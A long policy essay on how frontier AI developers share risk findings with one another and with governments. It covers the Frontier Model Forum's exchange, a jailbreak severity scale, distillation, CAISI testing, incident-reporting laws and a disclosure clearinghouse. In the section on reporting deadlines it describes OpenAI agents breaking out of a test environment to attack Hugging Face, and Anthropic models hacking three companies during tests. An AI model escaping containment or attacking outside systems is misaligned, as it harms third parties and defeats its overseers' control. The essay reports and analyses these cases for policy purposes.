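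Recent events only partly fit the charge that firms share voluntarily to keep regulation away. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight and later turned to a body of their own, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) relays an account in which a White House draft for a joint regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

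As of September they planned to start the new body by early 2027, without government oversight. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would hardly have asked for it. They may still prefer rules that they can meet more easily than smaller rivals can, so Gomez's charge is more plausible than the simpler charge that they only want to avoid regulation. In the same account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve the problem and said companies and policymakers sometimes set them up in response to public worry.

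A warning can be accurate even if the company that shared it had mixed motives, and a filter that stops a jailbreak works just as well if the company wanted good publicity. But motives do help predict what a company will leave out. A company that shares to improve its image will be quick to report a rival's weakness or its own clever safeguard, and slow to report that its newest model failed a test. Outsiders would therefore learn more from counting the embarrassing findings each member of a sharing agreement has reported than from knowing that the agreement exists.

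### Private warnings and public knowledge

Six companies that inform one another may feel less need to inform anyone else. Hospitals, smaller developers and independent researchers would then know less, even though they may have to deal with the consequences. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing already stays inside the companies. Public statements also let outsiders hold companies to account. If a company announces before training which outsiders will test its model, anyone can check afterwards whether they did.

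Some details still have to stay private, at least for a while. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. It makes sense to tell the people who can fix a problem first and everyone else once the fix is in place, as long as everyone else does get told.

Belfield suggests making some information public and sharing the rest privately. For example, a company could say publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government exactly which measures it uses. The same approach would work for dangerous capabilities. A developer could publish its conclusion and the kind of evidence behind it, and share the test questions privately.

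Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised early warnings and disclosure of their models' capabilities and risks in a declaration announced in Paris in November 2026. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced. Unless a law requires public disclosure or an outside auditor checks for it, a company under pressure will find it easier to tell a few competitors than to tell the public.

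## How sharing between companies works

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement on sharing in March 2025. In his published testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) calls it a voluntary "side agreement". This suggests it is separate from the terms of membership, so an outside company could perhaps sign it without joining the Forum. The agreement itself is not on the Forum's *Publications* list of September 2026, and outsiders know its terms only from the Forum's summaries.

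### Who takes part and what they can send

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. According to its *Membership* page, they must also publicly acknowledge the risks, have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, support outside research, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The Forum had revenue of only $3 million in the 2025 financial year, and its board has one employee from each member firm, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

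Members of the Frontier Model Forum can send one another information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. For vulnerabilities, the Forum says this includes "artifacts", presumably the text of a jailbreak as well as a description of it. For capabilities, it mentions only information.

The Forum has written protocols for these exchanges and built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure, meant to keep messages confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has not explained how any of this works, so outsiders don't know whether a message goes to all five other members or only some, how soon a firm should send a finding, what happens to a firm that misuses one, or whether a sender can stay anonymous. Anonymity would be weak anyway with only six members, because few firms could have produced a finding about an unusually strong model.

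### Nine permitted uses

Recipients may use what they receive only for the purposes below, which the Frontier Model Forum listed in its May 2026 brief.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve systems that spot attacks, and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for example by generating examples that close a known gap |
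| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-teaming exercises that find and reduce risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study safety, and help make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures |
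| Monitoring and detection | Get better at noticing odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The restriction exists because information about a dangerous capability can also be commercially useful to competitors. A biology team will be more willing to warn rival companies about a new model if those companies' product and sales staff are not allowed to use the warning.

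The list therefore rules out using a shared finding to make a model more capable, to choose a release date or a price, or to advertise against the company that sent it. A recipient can look for the same weakness in its own systems but not in anyone else's. On a plain reading, the list also doesn't include passing a rival's finding to a government or the public. The sender can still tell them, but if it doesn't, five other companies could know that a model is dangerous without clear permission to warn anyone. The full agreement may contain an exception for emergencies, though the Forum hasn't mentioned one.

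The line between safe and forbidden uses can be hard to draw in practice. Suppose a member shares 200 difficult biology questions with their answers. A recipient is allowed to test its model on them, but not to train the model on the answers, because that could make it better at dangerous biology. It is allowed to train the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals, because that closes a safety gap. Both kinds of training use the same file and often involve the same engineers.

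### Following one finding

A hypothetical case shows what the channel can and can't do. A developer asks 20 novices to plan a harmless stand-in for a biological attack. Ten can use only the internet, and the other ten can also use the developer's unreleased model. Outside experts grade the plans from 0 to 100. The average score is 30 without the model and 55 with it, a gain of 25 points. The developer's previous model produced a gain of only 5 points.

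1. **The developer classifies the finding.** It is a capability of concern. If the novices had needed a jailbreak to get the help, the developer would also have a vulnerability to report, and the engineers who fix jailbreaks would need that information separately.
2. **It describes the evidence.** Other firms need the size of the gain, the number of participants and their backgrounds, whether the model had its safeguards, and how much elicitation went into the test. If the grades within each group typically vary by about 20 points (one standard deviation), the 95% range for the gain runs from roughly 6 to 44 points. A firm that hears only "25 points" would be far too confident.
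3. **It removes what the others don't need.** The plans themselves stay inside the company, and so do the conversations that produced them. The developer also withholds its training methods, launch date and prices.
4. **The recipients act on it.** Their evaluation teams run the same exercise on their own models. Safeguard engineers adapt any filter that worked for the sender, and monitoring staff look for similar requests in their own traffic. Policy staff may decide to test earlier in training next time.

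In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members offered preliminary guidance on the third step. They proposed three tiers for the results of biological tests: information for the public, information for trusted experts, and information that stays private. The Forum explains in its annual report that the tiers are meant to balance openness against information hazards and "attention hazards". An attention hazard arises when publicity itself points would-be attackers towards a promising approach.

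In the invented case, the public could learn that the new model gives novices significantly more help. Trusted experts at other firms could also learn how the exercise worked and, in general terms, at which stage the model helped most. They couldn't check the grades without seeing the plans, but they could have the same graders assess an exercise of their own, or ask an outside laboratory that both sides trust to review the original.

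### Sharing, reporting and responding

Nothing has gone wrong in this case yet, so there is no incident. That would change if the developer released the model and, two weeks later, someone used a stolen university account to get help with a real plan. The developer would then have to stop the misuse, might have to notify an authority, and would have something new to tell the other firms. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these three tasks because people often treat them as one.

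| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before any harm | After a defined event, within a set period | Immediately, while the incident is still unfolding |
| Direction | Among all participants | From the company to an authority | Depends on who can help |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
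| In the invented case | The test result, and later the pattern of misuse | The misuse, if it meets the legal definition | Blocking the account and fixing the filter |

The Frontier Model Forum takes part only in sharing, and its slides for the May 2026 workshop rule out any role in mandatory reporting. It worries mainly that a message to another company might trigger a legal duty to report, and that lawyers would then advise staff to send less. Engineers can also learn from near misses and false alarms that are too minor or uncertain for a regulator, and a law that required reports of all of them would make the serious cases hard to find.

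The brief also warns lawmakers that the first reports will be unreliable if a deadline assumes that a company has already found the cause of an incident. It adds that an authority that receives reports may still lack the staff to act on them.

The argument about near misses is convincing, since an engineer who isn't sure what went wrong should be able to ask colleagues elsewhere without starting a legal process. But keeping sharing separate from reporting also suits the companies. The hypothetical test result could matter more to public safety than many incidents, yet companies can keep it within the voluntary exchange as long as nobody misuses the model. The separation protects the public only if another rule covers alarming test results.

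### What the exchange has produced

In February 2026, eleven months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information in all three categories. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum promised to say more later in the year about the guidance and test data for dual-use prompts produced under the agreement. In May it said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

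Outsiders can't check any of this. The Forum gives no count of messages, in total or by category. It describes no fix that a company made because of another's warning and mentions no outside audit. Most importantly for capabilities of concern, it has published no example of a shared capability finding, even a vague one, and all the examples it names concern weaknesses and defences.

The firms may regard capability findings as too sensitive to describe publicly. But they also have more reason to share jailbreaks than capability findings, because jailbreaks reveal much less about the sender's product. The public record is therefore what one would expect if the companies exchanged mostly jailbreaks, although it doesn't prove that they do.

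The Forum could partly answer this question by publishing how many findings companies share in each category each year, and the typical delay between discovering a finding and sharing it. Neither figure would help an attacker or identify a firm. An outside auditor could also ask each company whether it had failed to share any finding it should have.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that may bring stricter arrangements. Stan reports that they want to model it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Forum has not announced comparable powers over firms that break the sharing agreement or contribute nothing to it.

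### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum has also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Without a common scale, one company may call a jailbreak "serious" while another calls it "moderate", and a security team that receives 30 warnings can't tell which to deal with first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

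| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model is about as useful as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

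The scores combine into an overall rating from low to critical, and the capability gain limits what that rating can be. A jailbreak that anyone can use still rates low if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

This baseline moves as other tools improve, so companies may give the same jailbreak a high rating in 2026 and a low one in 2028. That makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but falling ratings won't show that safeguards have improved, because the other tools may have become more dangerous instead. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised companies not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

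The draft closely resembles one Anthropic published in July and worked on with its Glasswing partners. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write the later draft. Either way, some cooperation on jailbreaks happens outside the Forum's agreement.

### Who is outside

In its February 2026 update, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. Its September list of publications included no announcement of a new participant, and the latest membership news on the list was Amazon and Meta joining in May 2024. As far as the public record shows, no company has joined the exchange since it began.

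The companies outside the sharing arrangement include xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the leading Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Several of these companies release models that anyone can download. They can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so a warning before release would be especially valuable to them.

Companies without safety reviews most need advice, but they wouldn't qualify for membership. Members would also have good reason to hesitate before sending them working jailbreaks. The Forum could offer these companies less sensitive material, such as test designs and filters. That would probably reduce risk more than another exchange among the six firms that already spend the most on testing, although a careless recipient could still leak the material.

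Independent researchers are outside too, even though they find many of the flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, reports that developers often have no clear route for getting a jailbreak to the right team, and that its authors had to rely on personal contacts. It describes Anthropic's programme for CBRN jailbreaks as far more closed than its programme for cyber jailbreaks, and attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. If a flaw isn't reported to the right people at one developer, that developer can't share it with the other five through the Forum.

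### Copying a model

The best-documented use of the exchange since then concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for copying that often relies on covert access and breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

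In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, Hindustan Times). They wanted to detect the copying, identify who was responsible and stop it. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude.

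The safety argument is that the student can learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. A copy might then help with cyberattacks if it has strong coding skills, or with weapons if it has strong scientific reasoning. Refusals by recent open models barely hindered AISI's testers, which supports the worry about weak safeguards. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that some Chinese models that compete with American ones could have military uses.

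The companies also have money at stake. According to Bloomberg's source, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year. Open Chinese models are cheaper, so customers have a reason to switch even if the copies are safe. The companies had not yet shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

The commercial and safety motives for sharing don't always apply to the same cases. A company that copied only a chatbot's writing style and sold a cheaper product would hurt the original developer without making a biological attack more likely. A university group that copied a model's skill in virology and put the result online for free would do little commercial damage but might create a real danger. In her Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described researchers' use of distillation as largely accepted provided they aren't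 trying to build a commercial competitor. The usual test is thus whether the copying is meant to compete commercially, whereas companies sharing information only for safety would look at which skills the copy has and how well its developer protects it.

Information about distillation therefore belongs in a safety channel when the copied abilities include dangerous ones. This covers much of the problem, because attempts to copy a model's best coding and scientific reasoning will often transfer such abilities, but it doesn't cover every breach of a company's terms of use. The Forum's published categories don't mention distillation by name, and it fits them best as a threat when the copier gains access under false pretences. The rule on permitted uses is little help in deciding which cases belong, because blocking a copier's accounts protects both safety and revenue.

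The Frontier Model Forum's brief also acknowledges that legitimate users use the same techniques, which makes copying hard to detect. A false accusation passed to five other companies could cut an innocent research group off from most of the leading models at once. The more the exchange becomes a common defence against Chinese competitors, the harder it will be to use it to warn them about a dangerous capability. For now, uncertainty about competition law limits how much the firms share on the subject.

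### Lessons from cybersecurity

Companies in other industries have exchanged information about attacks for decades through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). American banks set up theirs in 1999. If one bank notices criminals sending malicious software from an internet address, it tells the centre, and the other members can block the address within minutes.

| | A typical ISAC | The Forum's exchange |
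|---|---|---|
| Members | Many organisations in one industry | Six AI developers |
| Main subject | Outside attackers and their methods | Attackers, flaws in models, and what the models can do |
| Acting on a warning | Often quick, such as blocking an address | Quick for some jailbreaks, weeks for a new capability test |
| What a warning reveals about the sender | That someone attacked it | Possibly how good its unreleased product is |

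The comparison with ISACs works well for threats and fairly well for jailbreaks. It works least well for capabilities of concern, because those warnings describe the sender's own product. Another difference is that most ISAC members are potential victims who want warnings for their own protection, while the Forum's members make the technology. Many of the likely victims, such as hospitals and water companies, don't take part in the exchange.

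The United States has started to bring some of these groups together to deal with software flaws. A coordination group announced in July 2026 includes AI developers and providers of essential services, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. It also includes developers of open models, though the White House didn't name them. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which checks reports of flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps distribute fixes.

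If a new model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, Gold Eagle handles the flaw, because the software's maker has to repair it, while the Forum's exchange covers the model's ability to find such flaws, because other developers may soon have models that can do the same. Gold Eagle has no role in biological or chemical capabilities, where there is usually no software to repair.

In 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for AI to have a centre of its own, partly to deal with distillation. A later proposal would make the whole AI industry eligible for the federal support that sectors such as energy receive (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels because he thinks building on established relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has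 a stake in the choice, but speed is a reasonable argument when models improve every few months. A new centre would be worth the delay mainly if it admitted the developers and likely victims that the Forum's exchange leaves out.

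## Sharing with governments, by choice and by law

Companies in the Forum's exchange can warn one another about a dangerous capability without telling any government. In the United States, most of the other ways officials can learn about it depend on the companies' consent. California and the European Union require some reporting, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Handing over the model

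The most direct way for a company to inform a government is to let officials test the model. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, these build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Amazon and Meta, the other members of the Forum, were not among them.

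CAISI tests models before release and can test them again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, for the same reason they use helpful-only versions in their own tests. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

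After a test, CAISI can tell the developer what it found and help the rest of the government understand what the model can do. Any changes to the product are voluntary, and CAISI's announcement mentions no power to delay a release. Officials still get better evidence from these tests than from a company's summary, because they can choose the tasks and decide how much effort to put into elicitation. They can also run the same test on several companies' unreleased models, which rival developers can't do.

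Microsoft signed a similar testing agreement with Britain's AISI at about the same time as its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. AISI publishes many of its results, including the attacks on simulated networks described earlier, so outsiders can compare them with a developer's own claims.

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November. In August, Congress began asking why. The centre, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute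 has been filling in.

The White House has also developed closer ties with the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

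Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Critics would have less to worry about if the centre still published its results, because readers could spot a suspiciously mild verdict by comparing it with AISI's or the developer's own.

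### A window of thirty days

President Trump created another voluntary channel with an executive order on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and choose a threshold.
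2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

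The government's 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners had it four weeks before the public launch, the government could have had it up to 58 days before. A draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property. It may share its assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

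The process covers only cyber capabilities. A model with ordinary hacking skills would not become a covered frontier model, even if its exceptional knowledge of virology made it dangerous. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order adds nothing in biology, where developers and officials have the least evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models, and that a civilian standards agency publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

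These proposals would slow the process, and a month is already short for a difficult assessment. The government has good reason to keep its test secret, since developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen. It could more easily publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, which would reveal much less and help a rural hospital find out whether it can apply.

The secrecy creates practical problems for developers too. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a company may not know beforehand whether its model will reach the threshold. Foreign developers may be reluctant to submit a model to an American intelligence agency. The firm also expects that companies that stay out may face informal pressure once their competitors join.

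An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finalised the framework for this process in August, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

### An accord with nothing to hand over

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The one-page document commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

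The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, so it is broader than the executive order. But the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four commitments involves sending findings to the government. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

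The accord could still indirectly improve what governments learn, because an outside auditor makes it harder for a company to overlook a bad result. However, ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

| Channel | What the company hands over | When | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Before and after release | Test them, advise the developer and inform other agencies |
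| AISI testing | Models, sometimes with safeguards disabled | Before or after release | Test them and publish results |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Models that reach a secret cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Assess them and help choose the partners |
| White House accord | Nothing specified | – | Nothing specified |

### What the law requires

A company can withdraw from all of these arrangements. The duties below are mandatory, although signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary.

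| Law | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 1, 2026 |
| California's act | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | January 1, 2026 |
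| California's act | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | The Office of Emergency Services | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | January 1, 2027 |
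| EU AI Act and code | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act and code | A new model with systemic risk | The AI Office | A report on its risks by the time it goes on the market | August 2, 2025 |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since August 2, 2026. Illinois has a frontier safety law as well.

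The reports California receives are exempt from public-records requests, although state officials may pass them to other parts of the state government or to the federal government. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. EU officials must also keep companies' trade secrets confidential. So a developer can report an incident without immediately telling its customers or competitors.

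The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

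If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model with dangerous biological knowledge, California law would not clearly require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. The European rule suits the danger better, because the authorities can do much more in the days after a theft than after an attack.

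None of the incident rules covers an alarming test result, such as the 25-point gain in the invented trial with novices. California's regular summaries probably wouldn't include it, because they concern risks from a developer's internal use of its models, such as a model escaping its controls. Under the EU code, the developer's report would have to address the result, but the AI Office might not see the report until launch day. Until then, the developer can choose whether to tell a government.

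### When the clock starts

The deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, or of its own model's part in one. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how long that can take. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of the public statements, and OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates of the attack and of the company's discovery.

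| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried out the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |

If all three laws had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had until July 23 under New York's rule, counting from July 20, until July 25 under the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, and until August 4 under California's rule. It went public in a day. But OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended, and during that week Hugging Face was investigating an attacker it couldn't identify. Better monitoring at OpenAI might have helped, but a shorter legal deadline would not have.

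It is also doubtful that California's definition covered the attack, since two of its four categories require death or injury and a third requires a catastrophe. The fourth might apply to agents that escape from a test, depending on whether they deceived their developer and how much risk their behaviour revealed.

In the second case, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones about three months later, a longer delay than in the first case. The people running the tests did not intend to attack any real system. A rule that exempts everything that happens during testing would not cover incidents like this.

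### Federal bills

Congress has not yet made any of this federal law. The bill closest to doing so is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on July 23. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

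The bill would also let the government act on what it learns. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary for AI security would license the organisations that carry out the reviews.

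Much of the argument is about whether federal rules should replace state laws. The June draft that the bill came from would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's office told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. One national rule would save companies from sending similar reports to several offices with different deadlines. But if the federal rule turned out to be weaker, or its enforcers lost interest, the states would have no rules of their own to enforce.

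By December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her co-sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require companies to report more kinds of incident. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a separate bill that combines testing before release with a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

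Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Trahan's version. But they will still face a president who has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

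### The Mythos and Fable case

In June 2026 the government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, and the voluntary channels did little to prevent the confrontation. In April Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing because of the model's cyber abilities. In June it released a stronger generation in two versions, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.

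*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to both. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and governments mostly use them for goods such as weapons and advanced chips. The government was less forceful with OpenAI that month, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

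Anthropic disputed the decision. According to the company, the trigger was a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, which got past the safeguards for some requests but did not unlock the model in general. Hersman (2026) sets out this account in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, an essay for the national security site War on the Rocks, and describes the government's conduct as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

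The government's case is less clear. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued. On June 30, after the two sides reached an agreement, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls completely and Anthropic restored access. The department added that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", so in its view the government can use this power again, even though it no longer needed to use it against these models.

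A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if the one thing it unlocks is the ability to break into hospital networks, so the word "narrow" doesn't settle whether the government overreacted. The Forum's draft scale for jailbreaks, published months later, scores scope separately from how much an attacker gains. Anthropic's public defence was mainly about scope. If officials were worried about the gain, the two sides could have agreed on every fact about the jailbreak and still disagreed about whether to withdraw the model.

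Timing explains part of the failure. The president had signed his executive order only ten days before the controls, and the agencies had until August 1 to design the process for submitting models. Anthropic and CAISI had an older testing agreement, but it had no settled procedure for deciding how to respond to an alarming result. Hersman describes what followed as a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

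The case also shows a weakness in the order. By its own terms, the order creates no compulsory licence, yet the government was able to take two models off the market under a different power. A company deciding whether to volunteer bad news therefore has to consider what officials could do with it under any law. If it thinks an early warning might get its product withdrawn, it has a reason to say less or to wait until it has a fix.

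A law that said when the government may intervene could reduce this fear. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would at least have to point to an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could still face a shutdown, but it could judge in advance which findings were likely to lead to one.

### A clearinghouse for capabilities

Two years before the Mythos dispute, O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an early warning system for findings of this kind. They adapted it from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. Their version has four steps:

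1. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it. The law would require some reports, and others would be voluntary.
2. A coordinator inside the US government receives the reports and picks out the important ones.
3. The coordinator passes these to "defenders". For each kind of risk, a lead agency would head a working group of defenders. AI companies and providers of computing power could help too.
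4. The defenders analyse the capability and prepare a response, if possible before the public learns about it.

In one of their examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks. The government and the developer then use that ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other example, an improvement to a freely available biological design tool makes it noticeably better at designing pathogens, and the reports help governments follow its progress and develop countermeasures over time.

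The value of the system depends on how much time it leaves the defenders:

**time to respond = days from finding to release − days to confirm the finding − days to assess the report**

Suppose a developer makes a finding 45 days before launch and takes ten days to confirm it, and the coordinator needs another five. Defenders then have 30 days before launch, which is enough if the danger is a software flaw that takes two weeks to fix. If it is a new biological threat and a countermeasure takes 300 days, they will need another nine months after launch. A clearinghouse can tell defenders about the shortfall but can't postpone the launch by itself.

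For this reason, the comparison with software flaws works better for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. Defenders against a biological threat have to rely on slower measures, such as stockpiling drugs or tightening the screening of DNA orders. An early warning still helps with these, but it would need to come during or before training, when the finding is least certain.

Deciding what to report is another difficulty. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed considered existing definitions of dangerous capabilities too vague. A company afraid of penalties might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while a company unsure of its legal protection might report too little. The proposal calls for a shared vocabulary for sorting reports by urgency and suggests the Frontier Model Forum as one organisation that could lead the work. It doesn't try to solve the unreliability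 of the tests, so the reports would contain all the uncertainties in the developers' own assessments.

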